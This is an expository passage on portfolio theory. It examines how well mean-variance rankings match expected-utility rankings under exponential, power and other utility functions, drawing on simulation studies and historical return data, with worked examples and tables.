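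For small risks, the trade-off between variance and skewness depends on prudence, −u‴/u″. Setting the variance and κ₃ terms equal shows that a person accepts one more unit of variance if κ₃ rises by 3 divided by their prudence. For exponential utility, prudence equals a, so with a = 5, κ₃ must rise by 0.6. Chiu's *Skewness Preference, Risk Aversion, and the Precedence Relations on Stochastic Changes* (2005) identifies the condition under which prudence also measures this trade-off for larger changes.

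Another way to keep the rule is to apply it to fewer people. Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Almost Stochastic Dominance and Moments*, consider only people whose utility function has a third derivative that doesn't vary too much over the possible payoffs. Its largest value can be at most 1/ε − 1 times its smallest, where ε is below one half. They prove that if two lotteries have equal means and variances, there is some ε for which everyone in the group prefers the one with the higher third moment.

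The group may be tiny, because when ε is close to one half, the third derivative must be almost constant and utility must be almost a cubic polynomial. Exponential utility's third derivative varies by a factor of exp(a × range of payoffs). For a = 1 and the payoffs from −3 to 4 above, that factor is about 1,100, so the group includes this person only if ε is below 0.001. Guo, Wong and Zhu acknowledge that their rule can let a negligible difference in a moment determine a choice, and they recommend checking that ε is well below one half.

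Fat tails raise the same problem. Haas (2007), in *Do investors dislike kurtosis?*, points out that distributions with very different shapes can share the same value of a moment, so the sign of a derivative doesn't determine how a person ranks lotteries by that moment. He therefore defines higher kurtosis by shape. Of two symmetric lotteries with the same mean and variance, the one with higher kurtosis has more probability near the centre and in the far tails, and less in between. Under this definition, everyone whose utility function has first four derivatives that alternate in sign, starting with positive, prefers the lottery with lower kurtosis.

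One of his examples compares a normal lottery with mean 5 and variance 2.8 to a mixture of two normals with the same mean and variance. The mixture draws from a normal with variance 1 with probability 0.8 and from one with variance 10 with probability 0.2. At a = 0.5, a person with exponential utility values the normal lottery at 4.30 and the mixture at 4.05. A higher fourth moment alone would not have guaranteed this order, because it does not imply the shape that Haas describes.

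### Power utility

For power utility, relative spread takes the place of spread. Let r be a lottery's standard deviation divided by its mean M. For small r,

ln(CE₁/CE₂) ≈ ln(M₁/M₂) − (g/2) × gap in r² + (g(g+1)/6) × gap in (skewness × r³)

Sornette and colleagues find the same scaling for the first risk term, the variance divided by squared initial wealth. If the gamble stays the same size, this term shrinks as initial wealth grows.

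Under power utility, unlike exponential utility, a higher mean helps in two ways, because it also lowers r when the standard deviation stays the same. The weight on skewness is g(g+1)/6 instead of a²/6, so at a wealth of 1 a person with g = 5 gives skewness 20% more weight than a person with a = 5. The next term includes a penalty of g(2g+1)/4 × r⁴ even if κ₄ is zero. At g = 5 and r = 0.20, this penalty is 0.022, compared with 0.10 for the r² term.

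Consider two lotteries over final wealth. The right-skewed one pays 0.9 with probability 0.8 and 1.4 with probability 0.2, and the left-skewed one pays 1.1 with probability 0.8 and 0.6 with probability 0.2. Both have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.20, and their skewness is 1.5 and −1.5 respectively. Adding a sure amount, drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.20, to the left-skewed lottery gives it mean-variance dominance. The table gives the rates of agreement for these lotteries and for versions with every deviation from the mean halved.

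| g | Standard deviation 0.10 | Standard deviation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 96% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% |
| 5 | 93% | 54% |

At g = 5 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the left-skewed lottery needs an extra 0.092 to be as good as the other lottery. At a standard deviation of 0.10, it needs only 0.014.

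## How often have the rankings agreed in simulations and return data?

In historical data, mean-variance rankings come very close to expected-utility rankings for people with relative risk aversion of about 1 or less, especially when they choose among diversified portfolios. The match is worse for more risk-averse people facing volatile or skewed returns. The studies use three measures of success, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

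### Three measures

Besides the rate of agreement on pairs, researchers use two other measures. Many studies report the correlation, across lotteries, between exact expected utility and an estimate of it from the mean and variance alone. Portfolio studies usually measure how much worse off a person is with the portfolio chosen by mean-variance analysis than with the one that maximises expected utility.

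Four imaginary lotteries show how far apart the three measures can be:

| Lottery | Exact value | Value estimated from mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| C | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| D | −10.0 | −10.0 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.9998 because D is far below the rest in both. But the estimates rank A, B and C in reverse order, so the columns agree on only three of the six pairs. A person who relies on the estimates picks A instead of C and loses 0.2.

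The correlation and the loss are easier tests to pass than agreement on pairs. A few very bad lotteries can push the correlation close to 1, and the loss stays small whenever the lotteries that the estimates misrank are nearly equal in value.

### Agreement on pairs

Samartzis and Pittis used simulations to test Haim Levy and Harry Markowitz's 1979 claim that mean-variance analysis maximises expected utility for anyone whose utility function is approximately quadratic, whatever the distribution of returns. Samartzis and Pittis conclude that too few utility functions are approximately quadratic for the claim to be of much use.

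Z is the return and 1 + Z is final wealth. The utility functions log(a + Z) and (1 + Z)^a were found to be almost quadratic, while −exp(−a(1 + Z)) and −(1 + Z)^(−a) were not under either an extreme-value or a stable distribution.

The two power functions look alike but imply different levels of risk aversion. With a between 0 and 1, (1 + Z)^a has a relative risk aversion of 1 − a, which is always below 1. For −(1 + Z)^(−a), it is 1 + a, which is always above 1. The log function has a relative risk aversion of 1 when a = 1. The dividing line between stronger and weaker agreement in these simulations therefore runs close to log utility, and exponential utility falls on the side with weaker agreement.

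The reason is the utility each function assigns to large losses. The next table compares four functions with the quadratic that matches their slope and curvature at a return of zero. They are scaled so that a very small loss lowers utility by about its own size, so a loss of 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01.

| Utility function | Relative risk aversion at Z = 0 | 30% loss: exact | 30% loss: quadratic | 90% loss: exact | 90% loss: quadratic |
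|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + Z)^0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.32 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| log(1 + Z) | 1 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −2.3 | −1.3 |
| −(1 + Z)^(−2) | 3 | −0.52 | −0.44 | −49.5 | −2.1 |
| −exp(−5(1 + Z)) | 5 | −0.70 | −0.53 | −17.8 | −2.9 |

For the square root and the logarithm, the quadratic approximation is nearly right at a 30% loss and has the right order of magnitude at 90%. For the other two, it misses most of the utility lost at 90%. Extreme-value and stable distributions produce such losses much more often than a normal distribution does.

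Two problems described earlier also affect these simulations. Both distributions can produce returns below −100%, where the power functions are undefined, and the results depend on the sample size when a stable distribution has infinite variance. This dependence on sample size may partly explain why the square root of wealth, whose expected value can be finite, looks close to a quadratic, whose expected value is minus infinity.

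### Pairs from actual markets

Jondeau and Rockinger report the mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis of weekly returns on three US shares from 1973 to 2003 and of monthly returns on three Asian stock-market indexes from 1975 to 2002. Putting these statistics into the cumulant expansion gives approximate certainty equivalents for exponential utility, which can be used to compare the rankings on real assets. A person with low risk aversion prefers the first asset in each pair below, and the table shows the level of risk aversion at which the preference switches to the second.

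| Pair | Score with k = a switches at | Person switches at |
|---|---|---|
| Gillette, Southern | a = 1.6 | a = 1.5 |
| Thailand, South Korea | a = 0.92 | a = 0.95 |
| Hong Kong, South Korea | a = 4.9 | a = 3.4 |
| Hong Kong, Thailand | never | a = 9, roughly |

In the two pairs at the top, the score's ranking differs from the person's only over a narrow range of risk aversion, and the difference hardly matters. At a = 1.55, for example, the person prefers Southern to Gillette by about 0.003% of wealth a week.

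The Hong Kong index is more of a problem because its returns are skewed to the left (−0.68), while South Korea's are nearly symmetric and Thailand's are skewed to the right (0.34). Anyone whose a is between 3.4 and 4.9 prefers South Korea, although Hong Kong has the highest score. Hong Kong also mean-variance dominates Thailand, with a higher mean (1.08% against 0.90%) and a lower standard deviation (8.7% against 9.8%), yet a very risk-averse person, with a above about 9, prefers Thailand. That threshold is rough because a times the standard deviation is about 0.8 there, and the omitted cumulants start to matter.

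The emerging-market figures are also uncertain because Jondeau and Rockinger report two different means for Hong Kong. Their portfolio results show 0.42% a month for a portfolio held entirely in Hong Kong, but their summary statistics show 1.08%. The two tables cannot describe the same returns, and a different mean would change the thresholds.

The same statistics give a rough test of whether the assets belong to one location-scale family, since assets in one family have the same skewness. Hong Kong and Thailand differ in skewness by 1.02, about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the two estimates as independent, so a common shape is unlikely. The North American and Asian share indexes differ by 0.62, or 1.7 standard errors, so a common shape remains possible. Skewness estimates depend heavily on a few extreme returns, so even 26 years of weekly data don't settle the question for the broad indexes.

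### Correlations across funds and shares

The best-known study is Levy and Markowitz's own. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, describes it in some detail. They treated each asset's past returns as its true distribution and used four collections of lotteries:

- annual returns on 149 investment companies
- annual returns on 97 individual shares
- monthly returns on the same 97 shares
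- annual returns on 19 small portfolios, each made of five or six of those shares, drawn at random without overlap

For each lottery, they compared the average utility of its returns with an estimate from its mean and variance. They tried log utility, (1 + R)^a with five values of a from 0.1 to 0.9, and −exp(−b(1 + R)) with six values of b from 0.1 to 10. Here R is the return, and b is the exponential-utility parameter written as a elsewhere.

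The last column of the table converts each correlation r into the probability that exact and estimated utilities rank a randomly drawn pair of lotteries the same way. If the two utilities are jointly normal across lotteries, this probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Lotteries | Utility | Correlation | Implied agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment companies, annual | (1 + R)^0.5 | 0.999 | 99% |
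| Investment companies, annual | log | 0.997 | 98% |
| Investment companies, annual | exponential, b = 3 | 0.949 | 90% |
| Investment companies, annual | exponential, b = 5 | 0.855 | 83% |
| Investment companies, annual | exponential, b = 10 | 0.447 | 65% |
| Small portfolios, annual | log | 0.998 | 98% |
| Single shares, monthly | log | 0.995 | 97% |
| Single shares, annual | log | 0.880 | 84% |

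Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly, so 65% is poor. The translation is least reliable in that row because expected utilities at b = 10 are far from normally distributed across funds. A year with a 40% loss counts about 150 times as much as a year with a 10% gain, so one or two funds with a very bad year can determine the correlation.

Every utility function except the exponentials with b = 3, 5 and 10 had a correlation of at least 0.997 for the investment companies. All of these high-correlation functions describe people with low risk aversion. The five power functions have a relative risk aversion between 0.1 and 0.9, log utility has 1, and the remaining exponential functions have about 1 or less at ordinary levels of wealth. The study therefore shows that mean and variance are nearly sufficient for people no more cautious than someone with log utility. Its only evidence about more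 cautious people comes from the three exponential functions with lower correlations.

Levy and Markowitz replied that b = 10 is pathological, because someone with this utility function would take a sure 10% return over an even chance of no return or a blank cheque. With exponential utility, this gamble is worth at most ln(2)/b, however large the cheque. That is a sure return of 7% at b = 10, 14% at b = 5 and 23% at b = 3. Markowitz cites a later survey he ran with two colleagues to find out which values of b people consider plausible.

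The objection holds for gambles with enormous prizes, but it doesn't remove the problem. A share fund never pays anything like a blank cheque, and a person can be very averse to ordinary losses without behaving like this utility function when offered a billion dollars. The objection also doesn't change the correlations of 0.949 and 0.855, and many finance studies treat values of b from 3 to 5 as ordinary.

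### How much of the failure comes from the formula

The poor results at high b probably come partly from the estimate and not from the shape of returns. The estimate that Markowitz considers usually the better one is the two-term Taylor approximation at the mean, described earlier for power utility. For exponential utility it ranks lotteries by

mean − (1/b) ln(1 + b² × variance/2)

This is not the score with k = b. Its penalty grows more slowly as the variance rises, and the difference is large when b times the standard deviation is near 2. Suppose F is a normal lottery with mean 0.14 and standard deviation 0.20, and G is a normal lottery with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.10. For a person with b = 10, the three calculations give:

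| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Score with k = 10 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Taylor estimate | 0.030 | 0.019 |

The score is exact, as it always is for normal lotteries with exponential utility, but the Taylor estimate wrongly ranks F first. A low correlation between exact utility and the Taylor estimate therefore does not always mean that ranking by mean and variance has failed.

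The choice of formula matters for log utility too. An older version of the approximation expands utility around a return of zero instead of the mean. For lognormal wealth with mean 1.10 and standard deviation 0.30, the exact certainty equivalent under log utility is 1.061. Expanding around the mean gives 1.060, and expanding around zero gives 1.051. Markowitz reports a comparison of six formulas on databases that include the real returns of the German and Japanese stock markets in the twentieth century, both of which had catastrophic periods. The three formulas that did well included the expansion around the mean but not the one around zero.

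### Shorter periods, more assets and options

For single shares with log utility, Levy and Markowitz found that going from annual to monthly returns raised the correlation from 0.880 to 0.995. Combining five or six shares raised it to 0.998. Both changes improve the match by reducing the spread of returns.

This design gives no weight to a crash that didn't happen during a fund's history, which may cover only a few years. Louis Ederington tried to fix this in 1995 by building 10,000 artificial years for each of 130 mutual funds, each year made of four quarters drawn at random from the fund's record. This gives more extreme years than the history contains, although it can't produce a quarter worse than the worst one on record. In 1994, Walter Hlawitschka tested options, which are a hard case because their payoffs are nonlinear. He combined ten call options with a 10% holding of Treasury securities,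 which keeps the investor from losing everything, and the estimates still did quite well.

According to Markowitz, most studies of this kind support the approximation. The main exception he names is Robert Grauer's 1986 study of heavily leveraged portfolios, where the approximation can be poor. He also dismisses Otto Loistl's criticism of the method because Loistl entered a 30% gain as 30 instead of 0.3. That mistake invalidates Loistl's numerical examples, but not his separate point about when the full Taylor series converges.

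### Measuring the loss from a mean-variance portfolio

An investor usually chooses from an unlimited number of portfolios, not from a list of 149 funds. *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984), by Yoram Kroll, Levy and Markowitz, extends the earlier work to this case. It compares the best portfolio for a given utility function with the best one an investor could find from means and variances.

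The ratio of two portfolios' expected utilities is a poor measure of the difference between them, because it changes when a constant is added to the utility function, even though the rankings don't. Suppose the best portfolio has an expected utility of −0.40 and the mean-variance portfolio −0.50. Adding 1 to the utility function turns these into 0.60 and 0.50, a ratio of 83%. Adding 10 gives 9.60 and 9.50, a ratio of 99%. In the comment *Mean-Variance versus Direct Utility Maximization*, Pulley (1985) accepted that the ratio Kroll and his colleagues used avoids this problem, but objected that it was still arbitrary. He wanted a measure that is the same for any two utility functions that rank lotteries identically. The difference in certainty equivalents meets this requirement and has the advantage of being an amount of money.

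Pulley's *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* (1983) uses historical security returns to compute the portfolio with the highest expected log utility and compares it with mean-variance portfolios. The approximations were very good in every case, and in many the portfolios were virtually identical.

Yusif Simaan used monthly returns on ten randomly chosen US shares to estimate how much an investor loses by choosing the mean-variance portfolio over the one that maximizes expected utility. The investor would have needed at most one extra cent per dollar to make up the difference, and a negligible amount if they could also hold a riskless asset.

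### A harder test

Jondeau and Rockinger suspected that random samples of US shares made the test too easy. They picked shares from the S&P 100 index whose returns were moderately or strongly non-normal (Delta Air Lines, Gillette and Southern), and added the three emerging markets and a set of broad indexes for North America, Europe and Asia. Their investor has exponential utility with parameter a from 1 to 20, must invest everything in risky assets and cannot sell short. They computed the portfolio that maximises expected utility and compared it with portfolios based on two, three and four moments.

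The table shows how much of the investor's wealth the two-moment portfolio puts in a different place from the best portfolio.

| a | Broad indexes | US shares | Emerging markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 2% | 7% | 8% |
| 20 | 5% | 16% | 14% |

Tests firmly reject normality for all three sets of returns, yet for the broad indexes the two portfolios are nearly the same. Rejecting normality is therefore a poor guide to whether mean-variance analysis will work, because a large sample can reveal departures that hardly affect investors' choices.

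For the US shares at a = 20, the two-moment portfolio holds 23% in Gillette and the best portfolio holds 7%. Gillette has the highest mean of the three shares, but its skewness is −1.3 and its excess kurtosis is 17. Adding the third and fourth moments moves the portfolio towards the best one. In the emerging markets, at high risk aversion, adding the third moment gives only part of the improvement, and adding the fourth gives most of the rest. At a = 20, the share of misplaced wealth is 14% with two moments, 11% with three and 3% with four.

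Jondeau and Rockinger estimate that the two-moment portfolio costs investors more than 10 cents per dollar for the US shares, and 52 cents in the emerging markets when a = 2. These figures can't be right. At a = 2, the two emerging-market portfolios differ only in how 3 cents of each dollar is invested, so the difference can't be worth 52 cents.

The portfolio moments that they publish allow a rough recalculation with the cumulant expansion. Expressed as a share of wealth per year, the cost comes to:

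| a | US shares | Emerging markets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 20 | about 1% | about 3% |

At ordinary levels of risk aversion, an investor can have 5% of their wealth in the wrong market and lose almost no expected utility. Expected utility is flat near the best portfolio, so the loss from a small mistake is roughly proportional to the square of its size.

Part of the cost at a = 20 again comes from the formula. Jondeau and Rockinger's two-moment portfolio maximises the Taylor estimate, not the score with k = a. At the variance of their emerging-market portfolio, the estimate gives variance about the same weight relative to the mean as a score with k = 12. The investor with a = 20 therefore gets a portfolio suited to someone much less cautious, and maximising the score with k = 20 might have given a better one.

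### Other utility functions

The investors considered so far have smooth utility functions and are risk-averse at every level of wealth. Full-scale optimisation is a method for investors who don't fit this description. It searches over portfolios, calculating the utility of every return in the sample, so it needs no summary of the distribution. Hagströmer, Binner and colleagues apply it to investors with bilinear and S-shaped utility and favour it over mean-variance analysis.

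Bilinear utility consists of two straight lines, with the steeper one below some critical return. It is concave, so mean-variance dominance still holds within a location-scale family. But because of the kink, which no quadratic can reproduce, a small chance of falling just below the critical return can matter a lot.

S-shaped utility is concave for gains and convex for losses, so a person with this utility takes risks to avoid a loss. The mean-variance and expected-utility rankings can then conflict even for simple lotteries. Suppose someone's utility from losing x is −√x, and they must choose between a sure loss of 1 and a fair coin toss for losing 0 or 2. The sure loss has a utility of −1 and the coin toss has an expected utility of −0.71, so they choose the coin toss, although it has the same mean and a higher variance. Restricting returns to normal distributions doesn't remove the conflict,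 because the location-scale theorem assumes risk aversion. Evidence that mean-variance analysis works well for investors with log or power utility doesn't show that it works for investors like this.

### A century of US returns

The most recent evidence comes from Whelan (2026), *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, which uses 1,196 months of real US returns, from July 1926 to February 2026. It covers two sets of assets, one of shares and long-term government bonds and the other of ten industry portfolios. The investor can also hold or borrow cash.

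Earlier derivations expanded utility around the investor's expected wealth, which itself depends on the portfolio, so the curvature of utility changed with every portfolio under consideration. Whelan expands it around the wealth that the investor would have by holding only cash. Curvature is then a constant, ρ, the relative risk aversion at that level of wealth. For a single risky asset whose return exceeds that of cash by m on average, with standard deviation s, the best share of wealth to invest is

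m / [ρ(s² + m²)]

With many assets, the investor holds the tangency portfolio, with the size of the holding divided by 1 plus the portfolio's squared Sharpe ratio. The squared monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.028 for shares and bonds and 0.033 for the industries, so the division reduces the holding by about 3%.

Whelan then adds the third-order term, which accounts for skewness, and recomputes the portfolio for ρ = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Cosine similarity measures how closely the asset mixes of two portfolios match, and it equals 1 when they are the same.

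| | Shares and bonds, ρ = 1 | Shares and bonds, ρ = 10 | Ten industries, ρ = 1 | Ten industries, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Increase in total risky holdings | 13.7% | 7.6% | 5.5% | 3.0% |

The weight of shares in the first set rises from 40.2% to at most 41.6%. No industry's weight changes by more than about 4 percentage points. Taking skewness into account therefore changes how much the investor holds more than what they hold.

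These figures apply only to power and log utility, for which relative prudence equals ρ + 1. Whelan assumes this relation and says it also holds for exponential and quadratic utility, but it does not. Relative prudence equals ρ for exponential utility and zero for quadratic utility. The correction is proportional to relative prudence divided by ρ, so for exponential utility the risky holdings would grow by about 7% in the first set and 3% in the second, whatever the risk aversion. For quadratic utility, there is no correction.

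### Why good portfolios don't settle the ranking of pairs

Raising ρ from 1 to 10 has little effect in Whelan's results, largely because the investor can hold cash. A more cautious investor buys less of the risky portfolio, so ρ times the standard deviation of what they hold stays close to the monthly Sharpe ratio. In Whelan's data this product is between 0.16 and 0.18 for every ρ, and when it is small, the terms beyond the variance are small too. In Jondeau and Rockinger's early experiments, the differences between strategies also virtually disappeared when the investor could hold cash.

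A person ranking two given lotteries can't scale them down first. In the earlier comparison of two Gumbel lotteries, with a = 5 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the left-skewed lottery needed a mean 60% of a standard deviation higher to match the right-skewed one. If a times the standard deviation were 0.17 instead of 1, the mean would need to be only 1% of a standard deviation higher.

Whelan's study also compares two approximations, so neither portfolio comes from maximising expected utility exactly. A third-order expansion leaves out fat tails, which mattered most in Jondeau and Rockinger's emerging markets. This omission could be serious for an investor with ρ = 1, whose portfolio requires a lot of borrowing and has a standard deviation of about 16% a month. A fall of about six standard deviations would leave this investor with nothing. Log utility would make that outcome infinitely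 bad, but a cubic polynomial gives it a modest finite value.

Whelan's argument for small losses also works only near the optimal portfolio. The second-order portfolio maximises its own objective, so moving slightly away from it lowers that objective very little. Two arbitrary portfolios may both be far from the best one, where expected utility is no longer flat and a ranking error can cause a large loss. For example, an investor who can mix Hong Kong and Thailand with each other and with cash hardly needs to know which is better alone, but one who must put everything into a single market does.
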